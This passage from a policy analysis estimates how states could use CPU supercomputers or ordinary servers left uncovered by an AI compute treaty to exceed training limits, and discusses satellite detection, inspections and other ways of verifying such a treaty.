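| China | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the measured rate holds | Yes | No |
| United States | Servers | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Japan | Probably | Probably | No | No known machine | No |
| Finland | Unknown | Yes | No | Yes | No |
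| Italy | Doubtful | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Germany | Servers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Russia | Servers | Yes | No | No | No |
| France, United Kingdom, India | Servers | Servers | No | Unknown | No |

Every large state has some way to exceed a limit of 10^24, and how easily it can do so depends mostly on the treaty's wording. If the treaty leaves only CPUs uncovered, China is the only state that can exceed a limit of 2 × 10^25. If it also leaves older GPUs uncovered, the United States, Finland and Italy can too. No state can exceed a limit of 5 × 10^26.

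On the broad reading of the MIRI draft, inspectors would monitor every machine named above, and the first two columns would be empty. A treaty that listed chips by manufacturer could leave out much more than old hardware. America's Aurora has 10,624 nodes with six Intel GPUs each. *AERIS* (2025), a paper on a weather model, rates each GPU at 458 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, for a total of 29 EFLOP/s. China's unlisted CNIS has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) rates each accelerator at 470 TFLOP/s, for a total of 21 EFLOP/s. If the treaty's list omitted either machine's chips, the host country could reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP in about four or five weeks at 30% utilisation. Aurora would still need 1.8 years to reach 5 × 10^26.

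Some proposals limit speed as well as total operations. According to the list compiled by Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would prohibit more than 10^19 FLOP/s and require a licence above 10^17, while Aguirre sets both limits ten times higher. LineShine's 16-bit peak is 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If Miotti and colleagues' rule applied to CPUs, LineShine would be illegal regardless of what it ran, even though it would need two decades to exceed their limit on training.

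China could exceed a limit of 10^24 within a year even if LineShine ran at a fortieth of its measured speed. At 2 × 10^25 the margin is only a factor of 2.4, so China would fall short if a language model ran at less than about 6.5% utilisation. Better software could not get LineShine to 5 × 10^26 within a year, because it would need around 18 months even at its theoretical peak.

Japan's result at 10^24 has a tenfold margin but depends on a utilisation rate that has not been tested. The answers marked "Servers" are the weakest because the 5% figure is an assumption. If it were 1%, Britain would need 12% of its servers and France 20%. Errors in the national server totals matter less. Doubling or halving Russia's count would change the share it would have to commandeer, but Russia would still fall far short of 5 × 10^26.

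### Whether this capacity matters

A treaty confined to AI chips might give inspectors no right to ask what such machines are running. One reason to leave the machines out anyway is that the largest are well known. LineShine, for example, has a public address and tops a public ranking, so a treaty could name it in an annex. But inspectors could know where it is without knowing what it is running, and owners can keep very large machines off the ranking, as OceanLight and CNIS show.

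A long run would also displace scientific work. Dongarra counts 14 projects on LineShine connected with the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing, including six finalists. They range from global weather forecasts to a simulation of a whole brain. A run to 10^24 would keep these users off the machine for about a week, no more than a long maintenance shutdown would. A run to 2 × 10^25 would keep them off for five months, but a government that thought the model important for national security would probably accept that.

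The power demand is a stronger objection. LineShine drew 42.2 MW during its Linpack test, according to TOP500 (2026). About 3,900 H100s at 40% utilisation would do the same training work on about 4 MW, assuming roughly 1 kW each, including the rest of the server. A state with access to accelerators would therefore have little reason to use CPUs. But a state whose accelerators were all under inspection could easily afford the electricity. At an assumed 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the run to 10^24 would cost about $760,000 on LineShine and the run to 2 × 10^25 about $15 million.

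The importance of uncovered compute depends mainly on how low the training limit is. Without a treaty, LineShine is far behind the frontier. It would take five months to perform 2 × 10^25 operations, the arithmetic of a model from 2023. The two largest AI sites, with the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s, could together do this in about nine hours at 30% utilisation, if they worked as one machine. Once a treaty is in force, those sites would be under monitoring and every party would have stopped at the limit. If that limit were 10^24, a state that reached 2 × 10^25 would have used twenty times as much computation as anyone else was allowed.

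Limits are also likely to fall as training methods improve. If the MIRI ceiling dropped to 10^23 after about two years, Fugaku would reach it in three or four days, and the CPU machine at rank 100 would reach it in two to four months. About 6,300 ordinary servers would reach it in a year. The draft already sets 10^23 as its post-training ceiling, so a state could use modest CPU hardware to modify an existing model long before it could train a new one of the same size.

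CPUs are changing too. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* presents LineShine as a merger of scientific computing and AI, two fields that have traditionally used different hardware. Intel's server chips now have matrix units as well. These units add little in a machine full of GPUs. They raised Aurora's mixed-precision speed per node by at most 6.7%, according to *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (2026).

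Matrix units could matter far more in a machine without GPUs. If they made a CPU ten times as fast at 16 bits as in FP32, a machine with a Linpack speed of only 8 PFLOP/s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year at LineShine's utilisation. The bottom 400 machines on the ranking average about 8 PFLOP/s, and dozens of states and companies could own one that fast. The factor of ten is illustrative, and nobody has shown such utilisation on Intel's CPUs at that scale. Still, matrix units in CPUs are the development most likely to make the table of states out of date.

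### Detection and the size of a site

If a treaty did cover CPU machines, inspectors would also need to check that the register wasn't missing any large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how well outside observers can find AI data centres. Satellite images work above about 10 MW, the power of roughly 10,000 H100s, because such sites need large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. Below that level the evidence is poor. One image classifier they cite found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below.

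The last two columns of the table add running times for H100s at 40% utilisation and for hardware as efficient as LineShine.

| Power | Size in H100s | Detection, if nobody hides the site | H100s: time to 10^24 | LineShine-type CPUs: time to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Mostly works | 3 days | 32 days |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Hard, because hospitals and hotels use similar cooling | 29 days | 317 days |
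| 0.1 MW | 100 | No distinctive sign from outside | 292 days | 9 years |

CPUs are easier to find than accelerators that do the same work because they draw more power. At LineShine's efficiency, the smallest site that could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year would draw nearly 0.9 MW, compared with less than 0.1 MW for H100s. The 63,000 ordinary servers would draw at least 18 MW. But finding a site doesn't reveal which chips it uses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, most of which would have an innocent purpose.

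They add that the 10 MW figure is based on one piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They think that if a state hides its sites, even facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to account for all use of known AI data centres and also establish that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of AI chips. The study covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. A 150-day run on LineShine is on that scale, equal to the work of about 3,900 H100s. But LineShine falls between known AI data centres and hidden computing, because it has no AI chips in the usual sense and nobody is hiding it.

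Baker and colleagues propose several methods that would carry over to CPU machines. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work don't depend on the type of processor, unlike security features built into AI chips. Baker and colleagues consider these three methods the closest to being ready, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A run on a national supercomputer would involve many people, including the scientists who lost their time on the machine.

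*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, relies on a similar mixture. It sets no training limit of its own. By Koopmanschap and Barten's classification, the proposal calls for finding undeclared sites through satellites, aircraft, power records, whistleblowers and interviews, and allows inspections at short notice. These inspections could settle doubts about a CPU hall, provided the treaty let inspectors enter a building with no registered AI chips.
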